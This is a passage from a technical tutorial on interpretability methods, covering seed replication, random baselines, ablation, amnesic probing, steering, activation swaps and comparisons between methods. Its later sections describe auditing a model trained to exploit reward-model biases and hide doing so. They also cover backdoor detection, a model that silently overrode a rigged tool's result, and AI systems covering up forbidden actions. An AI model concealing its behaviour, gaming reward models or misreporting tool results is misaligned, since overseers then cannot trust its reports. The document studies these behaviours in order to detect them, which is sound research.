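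Random networks do not always score this well. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly separated trained one-layer models from random ones. Earlier work on models that play chess also found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Researchers therefore need to rerun the baseline for each new model or kind of data.

### What a failed repetition refutes

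If a neuron gets a new label on new data, the old label does not hold for inputs in general, though it may still be accurate for the data it came from. Someone who studies only Quora questions could use "asks about the meaning of a song" for neuron 221 if the label also predicts the neuron's weaker activations there. Two labels can also both be right, as "plant" and "potted plant" may be, so the analyst should score each label on the other dataset before concluding that they conflict.

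If a feature is missing from other seeds' dictionaries, the original dictionary is not the only way to divide up the activations, but the feature's description can still predict when it activates. Instability is a bigger problem for claims that a network lacks a concept, because failing to find a feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Suppose a feature for deception appears in 40% of dictionaries trained with different seeds. A single dictionary would miss it 60% of the time, while five independently trained dictionaries would all miss it about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

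If a random baseline scores as well as the method, the score is not evidence that the method found learned structure. The features may still reflect learned structure, as the entropy results suggest, but the analyst needs another measure to show it.

A feature that reappears across seeds can still be flawed. Some errors, such as absorption, should recur in every run because training favours them. For example, training with a hundred different seeds might produce an "animal" feature that fails to activate on dogs every time.

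### A short protocol

1. Before repeating anything, write down the description, the inputs it should cover and the score that would count as success.
2. Score the description on a second dataset with enough examples of the concept. Use data similar to the network's training data if the claim is about its normal behaviour, and add a different kind of text or image if the claim is meant to be general.
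3. For a learned dictionary, train at least three versions that differ only in their seeds. Report the reappearance rate of the features that matter to the claim as well as the average. If the amount of training data is in doubt, repeat this with more.
4. Put frozen dictionaries and a randomised network through the same pipeline, with several seeds each. Report the difference from the baseline separately for every measure.
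5. Restrict the claim to what held up. "In 9 of 10 dictionaries, a feature activates on country names in legal citations" is a claim that others can check, whereas "the network has a legal citation feature" goes further than the evidence.

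## Testing whether the network uses what was found

A description can predict a unit's activations perfectly even if no later layer uses the unit. Suppose two neurons both output 1 when the input shows a dog and 0 otherwise, but the next layer gives the second neuron a weight of zero. The label "dog" fits both, and a probe could decode "dog" from either, but changing the second neuron's activation never alters the network's output. A researcher can tell the two apart by changing each neuron's activation and running the rest of the network to see whether the output changes.

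### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that are useless for their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some networks saw only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help them answer. Others saw the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. A probe then predicted the tense of new sentences from the networks' sentence vectors. For one network design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

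Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random initial word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal. In a separate artificial task, networks had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant letter "c" into half of the strings at random. Training gave the networks no reason to use the "c" but little reason to discard it, and probes could detect it well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

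### Four ways to change an activation

In the table, h is an activation vector and v is a direction of length 1. The vectors h_A and h_B come from two inputs that differ in the concept, such as a sentence with a singular subject and the same sentence with a plural one.

| Test | Changed vector | Result that supports the explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h with one unit set to zero or to its average | Behaviour that needs the concept gets worse, and other behaviour hardly changes | Other units that are about equally active |
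| Projection | h − (h · v)v | The same as for ablation | Random directions that remove as much of the vector |
| Steering | h + αv | The output moves towards the concept | A random direction of equal size, or one that changes the output as much |
| Swapping | h_B + (h_A · v − h_B · v)v | The output for B changes to fit A's value of the concept | A random direction, and swaps between inputs that share the concept |

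Let v = (0.6, 0.8), h_A = (2, 1) and h_B = (1, −0.5). The projections of h_A and h_B onto v are 2.0 and 0.2. Projecting v out of h_A gives (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. Steering h_A along v with α = 1 gives (2.6, 1.8). Replacing h_B's projection onto v with h_A's gives (2.08, 0.94), whose projection onto v is 2.0.

Ablation and projection test whether the network needs the information, while steering tests whether the direction can change the output. TCAV's derivative measures the effect of steering by a tiny amount. Swapping is a more specific test, because the researcher can predict what the new output should be.

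The size of the control matters most when a test removes something. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a random direction accounts for only 1/768 of a vector's squared length on average, while a direction for a common concept may account for far more. Removing one random direction is therefore not an equal control for removing one concept direction.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used projection to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words.

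1. Train a linear probe for the property on the last layer's vectors.
2. Project out the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Measure how well BERT predicts words from the changed vectors.
5. Repeat step 4 after removing the same number of random directions.

In this version of the experiment, the input included the word that BERT had to predict, and BERT's word accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

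| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
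| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The rank correlation between how accurately a probe decoded a property and how much removing that property harmed BERT's performance was close to zero (p = 0.871). Phrase boundaries are the clearest example because a probe could decode them well, but removing them did no harm. BERT may still use them in earlier layers, since this test changed only the last one.

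The correlation itself is weaker evidence. Guessing the most common label is 86.1% accurate for named entities but only 11.4% for grammatical roles. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats that guess gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the damage. Both correlations come from only six properties, with very different numbers of directions removed, so neither is much evidence about probes in general.

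When the researchers hid the word from BERT, so that it had to rely on context, removing coarse part of speech lowered word accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell much more on conjunctions (from 78.0% to 4.3%) than on nouns (from 42.9% to 34.3%). After the removal, BERT often predicted nouns and verbs where the sentence needed a word like "and" or "of".

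### When removal damages other information

For grammatical roles, removing random directions did nearly as much harm as removing the targeted ones. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Word accuracy recovered to 92.7% for fine part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical roles, so removing grammatical roles had also destroyed other information.

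In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with more precise methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction that runs from the average of the vectors without that label to the average of the vectors with it. LEACE provably removes all the information that a linear probe could use while changing the vectors as little as possible. Each cell gives word accuracy after targeted removal, then after random removal.

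| Method | Grammatical role | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With repeated probes, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties. For fine part of speech, the repeated probes removed 765 of the 768 directions, while the newer methods removed only 45. With the newer methods, all three properties still mattered, but much less than the first experiment had suggested. Removing grammatical roles lowered word accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points instead of about 87. Random removal is a weak control for these methods because 45 directions are only 6% of the space. Better evidence comes from giving back the correct labels, which restored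 word accuracy to about 97% for every property.

A removal method can fail by leaving some of the concept in place or by damaging something else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) combines completeness C and selectivity S, both between 0 and 1, in one score:

reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

A method that changes nothing has S = 1 and C = 0, so its score is 0. A method that removes 90% of the concept (C = 0.9) but has a selectivity (S) of only 0.3 scores 0.45. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that more powerful interventions may remove a concept more completely but also do more collateral damage, which makes a change in behaviour hard to interpret.

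### When other parts compensate

An ablation can also understate a component's importance. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have made them better at coping with such losses.

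*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) used a million tokens to measure how much the rest of a model compensates when a single attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block, is removed. In Pythia-1B, later parts of the model compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, leaving only a small effect on the output. For example, if a head adds 3 points to the score of the correct word, and other heads add 2 more than usual when it is missing, removing it lowers the score by only 1. Researchers can detect this compensation by also measuring the head's direct contribution to the output, or by removing the head and its likely replacements together.

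Probes can also detect information in later layers after a projection has removed it from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The projection removes only what a linear probe can detect, and later layers can convert what is left into a form that a linear probe can detect.

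### Describing a unit by its effect on the output

Steering can also generate a description of a feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature by the words it promotes. The first method, VocabProj, applies the logit lens to the feature's direction. The second, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value on 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most. In both methods, a language model then summarises the resulting tokens.

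One feature activates mainly on text about business and competition but promotes words about war. Together, the descriptions of its inputs and outputs suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The two descriptions can differ and both be correct, because one set of weights determines when a feature activates and another determines what it adds. For example, the "John" neuron activates on both hacking and Bible study but adds the same name in each case.

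Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. In the output test, they steered with the feature and with two random features, adjusting the strengths so that all three changed the next-token predictions equally. A judge model then picked the text that best matched the description, where guessing would succeed one time in three. For dictionary features in Gemma-2's residual stream, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with descriptions based on highest-activating inputs, 56.5% with VocabProj and 54.9% with TokenChange. The descriptions based on inputs did better on the input test. Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both tests.

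The researchers also compared 100 pairs of descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41 pairs the input-based and output-based descriptions were similar. In 23 they covered different aspects that made sense together, in another 23 the output-based one was more general, and in 13 they had no clear relation.

Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that had never activated on the reference data and wrote prompts from the tokens they promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of such features in the residual stream and 9.1% in MLP layers. Many of these features needed only a start marker and one token, so activating a feature this way does not show that it has a role in ordinary text. Both methods depend on the model's vocabulary and may miss features that track something hard to put into words, such as a token's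 position.

### Activations outside their normal range

Some steering experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(a − 5), where a is the steered value and normally stays below 4. The neuron outputs 0 on ordinary inputs, but if steering raises a to 8, it outputs 3. Any resulting change in the network's output comes from a mechanism the network does not normally use.

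Even values that are normal individually can form an abnormal combination. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods shift activations away from natural ones: adding the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and learned swaps.

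Shifting activations outside their normal range doesn't undermine most claims if the shift has no effect on later layers, but it is a problem if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to give the expected answer. Steering at several strengths, including some within the feature's normal range, helps show whether an effect depends on extreme values.

### Swaps that activate a dormant path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a swap can succeed along the wrong direction. Their example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden neurons:

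h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first neuron carries x but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output. Suppose we replace the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not involve the third neuron, in the activations for an input of 1 with the component for an input of 5. The difference in projection is 4/√2, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1) and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The first neuron supplied the difference between the inputs, and the second, normally 0, passed it to the output.

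They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model has to continue a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the correct next word is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first. DAS trains a direction so that swaps along it produce the desired answers. They then measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

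| What the researchers swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that doesn't affect the down projection's output, and swapping the MLP's whole activation had the opposite effect. DAS found an effective direction even after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because all information passed between layers at a token goes through it, and checking any direction by more than its effect on the answer.

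In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, describe such cases as facts about the geometry of representations, not illusions. In the copying network, they applied the same check to the third neuron, which everyone agrees is the right answer. When they removed the part of its direction that the output ignores, only 20% of the effect remained, so the check would reject a correct explanation.

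The 20% figure comes from removing part of the direction without restoring its length. Rescaling what remains to length 1 restores the full effect of the swap, but it does the same for the equivalent swap with the misleading direction. The check therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, where the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP can affect the residual stream in hundreds of directions.

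Wu and colleagues also object that the swap in the MLP changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers. On the other measure, a tiny change can produce a large percentage, since lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component seldom decides the answer alone, but that three components with this much influence would decide it. They also concede that in the copying network, a different choice of coordinates would make the misleading direction look like the real one. For GPT-2, their argument depends on treating MLPs and attention heads as natural units.

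In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to create cases with a known answer. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When DAS was trained on models whose pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of its successful swaps on this task relied mainly on the pathways. Distance from normal activations did not reveal these misleading swaps, which were often closer to normal than the genuine ones.

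In another check, the researchers forced every later neuron back into the range it has on ordinary inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard swaps failed this check. The check caught 80 to 94% of the misleading swaps when the planted pathways drove individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was abnormal. The low failure rate in the unmodified models therefore rules out only pathways that drive individual neurons out of range.

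Liu and Chen found possible cases of swaps succeeding through the wrong mechanism in Qwen2.5-7B, on a task of matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. They prevented DAS from using the direction it had originally found and the one to four directions along which the activations varied most. About 30% of the swaps that still succeeded relied on neurons outside their normal range. Liu and Chen could not confirm that these swaps used the wrong mechanism, because they had no planted pathway to compare with.

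## Choosing a method from direct comparisons

A method can pass its own tests and still be a poor choice if another method does the same job better or with fewer resources. Several studies have compared methods on the same task. The best method depends on whether the goal is to help people predict a network's answers, detect a concept that a researcher can already name, or discover one that nobody thought to look for.

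### Helping people predict a network's answers

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. Explanations generally improved people's subjective understanding, which researchers measure with questionnaires, but had mixed effects on objective understanding, which they measure with tasks such as predicting a model's output.

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran such a prediction test with 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw ten photographs and guessed which of four scenes the network had chosen for each one. Three groups received a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they saw in each photograph. The interface added up each scene's weights for the ticked concepts. In one of the paper's explanations, a bed adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and a sofa subtracts 1.3, so someone who mistakes a sofa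 for a bed makes the score 5.5 too high. A fourth group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with standard deviation | 64.8% ± 23.9 | 63.2% ± 26.9 | 63.6% ± 22.2 | 60.0% ± 30.2 |
| Share of the concepts present that people ticked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

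Guessing would be right 25% of the time. For the concept groups, accuracy is the share of photographs for which the ticked concepts gave the network's answer the highest score. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct concepts would do so, so perfect ticking would have scored 100%. All the errors therefore came from people misjudging what was in the picture rather than from faulty explanations. Participants spent about 1.4 seconds on each concept when there were 32, compared with 2.2 seconds when there were eight.

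The advantage of eight concepts over example images is too uncertain to rely on. If each group had about 31 people, the standard error of the 4.8-point difference is

√(23.9² / 31 + 30.2² / 31) ≈ 6.9 points

The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −9 to +18 points, so the concept lists may help somewhat or not at all, and they took longer.

After seeing how often explanations of each length matched the network's answers, participants also chose the length they preferred. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64, the longest option. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying below 32. This limit reflects people's preferences more than their performance, since accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

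Plain examples did even better in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* by Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022). They generated artificial images so that they knew which attributes influenced the network, then asked 240 people to identify those attributes. People who only compared images and the network's predictions did better than people given concept-based explanations. Counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the network to answer differently, worked about as well as the plain examples. Artificial images with a few adjustable attributes are simpler than photographs, so the size of the gap may be different for photographs.

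Neither study shows that concepts help people more than examples do. Designers of explanations for ordinary users should start with images and the network's answers to them, and add concepts only if a second group of users does better when given the concepts too.

### Detecting or steering a concept with a known name

When a researcher can name a concept and collect examples of it, methods that learn from those examples usually perform best. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two Gemma-2 models. The detection task tested whether a method could recognise text containing a concept. The steering task tested whether it could make the model include the concept in fluent answers that still followed the user's instruction.

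One of the best detectors was also one of the simplest, the difference in means:

v = average of h on texts with the concept − average of h on texts without it

Projecting a new activation vector onto the concept vector v indicates whether the concept is present. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method that changed activations, and fine-tuning came next. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at detecting concepts or at steering.

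Two choices in the benchmark's design affect what this means. A language model wrote the texts and had to include each concept in its response, "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", so the texts may mention the concept more obviously than ordinary ones do. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of dictionary features, and the benchmark used the described feature to represent each concept. If a description was wrong, the autoencoder lost points even if another of its features would have matched the concept.

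*Steering LLMs?* offers a partial rebuttal based on this weakness. With a supervised procedure for choosing and labelling features, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. When the procedure used only its interpretability-based parts, the chosen features still had a surprisingly strong effect on whether the output contained the concept. Poor labelling therefore explains at least part of the earlier failure. But a supervised procedure needs labelled examples, and anyone who has those can also compute a difference in means in seconds. Coming close to LoRA also still leaves sparse autoencoders behind prompting, which had done best on the benchmark.

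Dictionaries might still help when the data is poor. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by training probes on dictionary features and on ordinary activations, using 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. They tried four difficult conditions: few examples, very unequal groups, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. They expected dictionary features to help because each should already be close to a concept, leaving the probe less to learn.

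Probes on dictionary features beat ordinary probes on some individual datasets. To test fairly whether a researcher could have known when to use them, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the most promising probe for each dataset without looking at the test results. Adding dictionary probes to the candidates did not consistently improve results over choosing among ordinary probes alone. The autoencoders also seemed good at exposing misleading patterns and bad labels in the datasets, but simple methods achieved similar results.

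A researcher without labelled examples can use a model's neurons to detect harmful text or steer the model. In the second part of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on their highest-activating passages, automatic descriptions and Jacobian-lens word lists. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for similar texts, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons are therefore sensible to use until labels are available, and comparing their detection score with that of a keyword search shows whether looking inside the model has helped.

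### Discovering what nobody thought to look for

A probe can only test for a concept that the researcher has already chosen. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that the negative results for sparse autoencoders mostly come from tasks in which the researcher already knew the concept, while the successes come from tasks in which the goal was to discover it.

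Suppose a company wants to know why customers abandon conversations with its chatbot. It has 1,000 abandoned conversations and 1,000 completed ones, but no theory. A dictionary allows the following search:

1. Compute every feature's average activation on each conversation.
2. Rank the features by how much they differ between the two groups.
3. Read the inputs that activate the top features, and write a description of each.
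4. Check on new conversations whether the described property predicts abandonment.

The last step is essential because, with 16,384 features and the usual 5% significance level, about 819 would appear to differ even if the groups were identical.

HypotheSAEs, a tool from several of the same researchers, takes this approach. On real collections of text, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods. This is good evidence that dictionaries can suggest hypotheses about data, but weaker evidence about how networks work, because a property can distinguish two groups of texts without playing any part in the network's computation.

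Neurons can also be used for discovery. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. In models with deliberately planted problems, including backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off), the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours without a new dictionary. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which a drop in test accuracy alone would not have revealed.

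Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that someone still has to interpret the output of older tools. Text autoencoders and activation oracles avoid this difficulty. An activation oracle is a language model that answers specific questions about an activation vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. A question also suggests an answer, so an oracle asked whether the model represents the user as Russian can guess "yes". A text autoencoder that mentions Russian without being asked gives stronger evidence.

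### Three tools in one audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared discovery tools on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a known hidden behavior. The model had learned from documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

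Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated as an AI agent. In every run it could prompt the model, and in some runs it could also use a text autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, its report had to go beyond the chocolate and establish that the model had learned that its habits were documented biases of reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the text autoencoder | Effect of adding the sparse autoencoder |
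|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining documents only | No benefit, since search alone worked well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |

The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. The text autoencoder's descriptions sometimes explicitly mentioned that idea. The text autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found, so it mainly helped explain why the biases occurred together.

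This counts against the view that dictionaries are the natural tool for discovery, although the comparison was uneven. Both autoencoders learned from general text that did not include the invented study, but only the text autoencoder started as a copy of the suspect model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the documents. In an earlier audit of this kind, Bricken and colleagues found that agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the suspect model and failed with one that had not seen the documents.

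An outside auditor, not knowing the answer, would also have had to try several layers. The researchers placed both tools at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Text autoencoders at a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, often mentioned specific biases but did not mention reward models. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rules that gave credit for evidence from inside the model, then adjusted the rules until the automatic grader agreed with their own verdicts on 22 reports.

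Searching the training data was the strongest tool when the agent looked in the right part of it. Agents given only the pretraining documents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Agents given all the data did worse because they assumed the problem came from later training and searched that data instead.

### From complete accounts to particular questions

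Comparisons like these test whether a method answers a particular question. Complete decomposition is more ambitious, as it aims to break a network into interpretable parts and explain how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's team has moved away from that aim. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with descriptions of models at other levels of abstraction.

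One reason to study a model's internal representations is that its written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is to investigate incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Finding out why often requires knowing what the model represented at the time.

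A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar move by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. These decisions reflect what two leading teams consider urgent, but they aren't experimental evidence about whether a complete decomposition is possible. A team planning over a longer period could reasonably choose differently.

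### What each method costs

The resources these methods require differ by several orders of magnitude. The storage figures below assume activation vectors of 3,584 numbers, as in Qwen 2.5 7B, with two bytes per number.

| Method | Labels | Computing | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | None | One pass over the reference data | Only the top examples and descriptions |
| Nearest neighbours | None | One pass over the reference data | About 7 gigabytes per million vectors |
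| Linear probe | From a few dozen to thousands of examples per concept | Very little once the vectors are stored | About 7 kilobytes per concept |
| Sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features | None for training, but every feature needs a description | Training on hundreds of millions of vectors or more | About 1.9 gigabytes |
| Text autoencoder | None from people, but another model writes the starting descriptions | Reinforcement learning with two language models | About 1.7 times the size of the model, for a layer two-thirds of the way through |

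Most of the work in building a probe is usually labeling data, and each new concept needs its own labels. A dictionary takes far more resources to train but then covers every concept it has learned. A team with three concepts to detect is therefore better off training three probes. Downloading an existing dictionary can change that choice, because the team then only has to describe and check its features.

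A text autoencoder still takes a lot of computation to run after training. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation at one layer would produce about five million tokens of text, whereas a probe needs only 3,584 multiplications per token. For continuous monitoring, a team could run the text autoencoder on a few puzzling conversations and then train a probe to detect whatever they find.

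Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of dictionary features, so a dictionary is worth training only if it reveals something that analyzing the neurons would miss.

### A table for choosing

| Question | Start with | What a positive result establishes | Likeliest error | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does this activation vector resemble? | Nearest neighbours among words or patches in context | The vector lies close to vectors from certain inputs | A hub or one dominant coordinate produced the match | Standardise the vectors and search again |
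| What does this neuron or feature respond to? | Top inputs, plus samples from lower activation bands | The description predicts activations on this kind of data | The label is too broad or too narrow | Test near misses, such as other days for "Monday" |
| Does this layer contain a concept I can name? | A linear probe or a difference in means | A simple function can decode the concept | The probe learned the wording or source of the examples | Train a word-count classifier on the same examples |
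| What is here that nobody thought to look for? | Neurons or an existing dictionary for many inputs, a text autoencoder for a few puzzling ones | There is a hypothesis worth testing | The description contains an invented detail, or the feature is a chance finding | Compare the claim with the input, then with new inputs |
| Does the network use what I found? | A swap between inputs that differ in the concept | Changing this part of the vector changes the output as predicted | The swap activated a path that is normally dormant | Repeat with a random direction and at normal activation levels |
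| Will an explanation help people predict the answers? | Example images or texts with the network's answers | People predict new answers better than without it | People misjudge which concepts are present | Give a second group only the examples |

A case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how the rows relate. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

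Nobody knew what to look for, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with a text autoencoder. Its descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

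The account was still a hypothesis, because comparing the descriptions with the transcript could not confirm what the model had relied on. The researchers therefore used an attribution graph, which estimates from gradients how strongly dictionary features affect a particular output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active on the original problem, before the tool had returned anything, and its estimated effect on the output was stronger than that of a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result. The graph gave the account support from a second method, for this one conversation.

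To test whether the model uses the earlier answer, an analyst could pair this problem with one whose answer is 386 and swap in the relevant part of that problem's activations at the problem tokens. If it does, the model should tend to report 386. A swap at the tool's result should have less effect, and swapping in a random direction of the same size should not push the model toward 386.

Editing the description offers another test. If z is the original text, z′ is the same text with 491 changed to 386, and R is the reconstructor, the analyst can steer the model along

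Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this technique on a poem in which the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". When they edited the description to be about a mouse, the new rhyme appeared in only about half the attempts. A failed edit would therefore be weak evidence against the account, while a consistent change to 386 would be good evidence for it.

To support a general claim about the model, the analyst would need perhaps 200 problems. These would include tool errors of one, ten and several hundred, and some problems too hard for the model to solve without the tool. If the model relies on its own earlier answer, it should override the tool often on easy problems and rarely on those it cannot solve alone.

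If the pattern holds and the team wants to detect it while the model is in use, the team could train a probe, since the concept now has a name. The training data would be pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the model reports the tool's result correctly. The baseline is a short program that compares the number the tool returned with the number in the reply. If the program catches the same cases, the team doesn't need the activations for this job.
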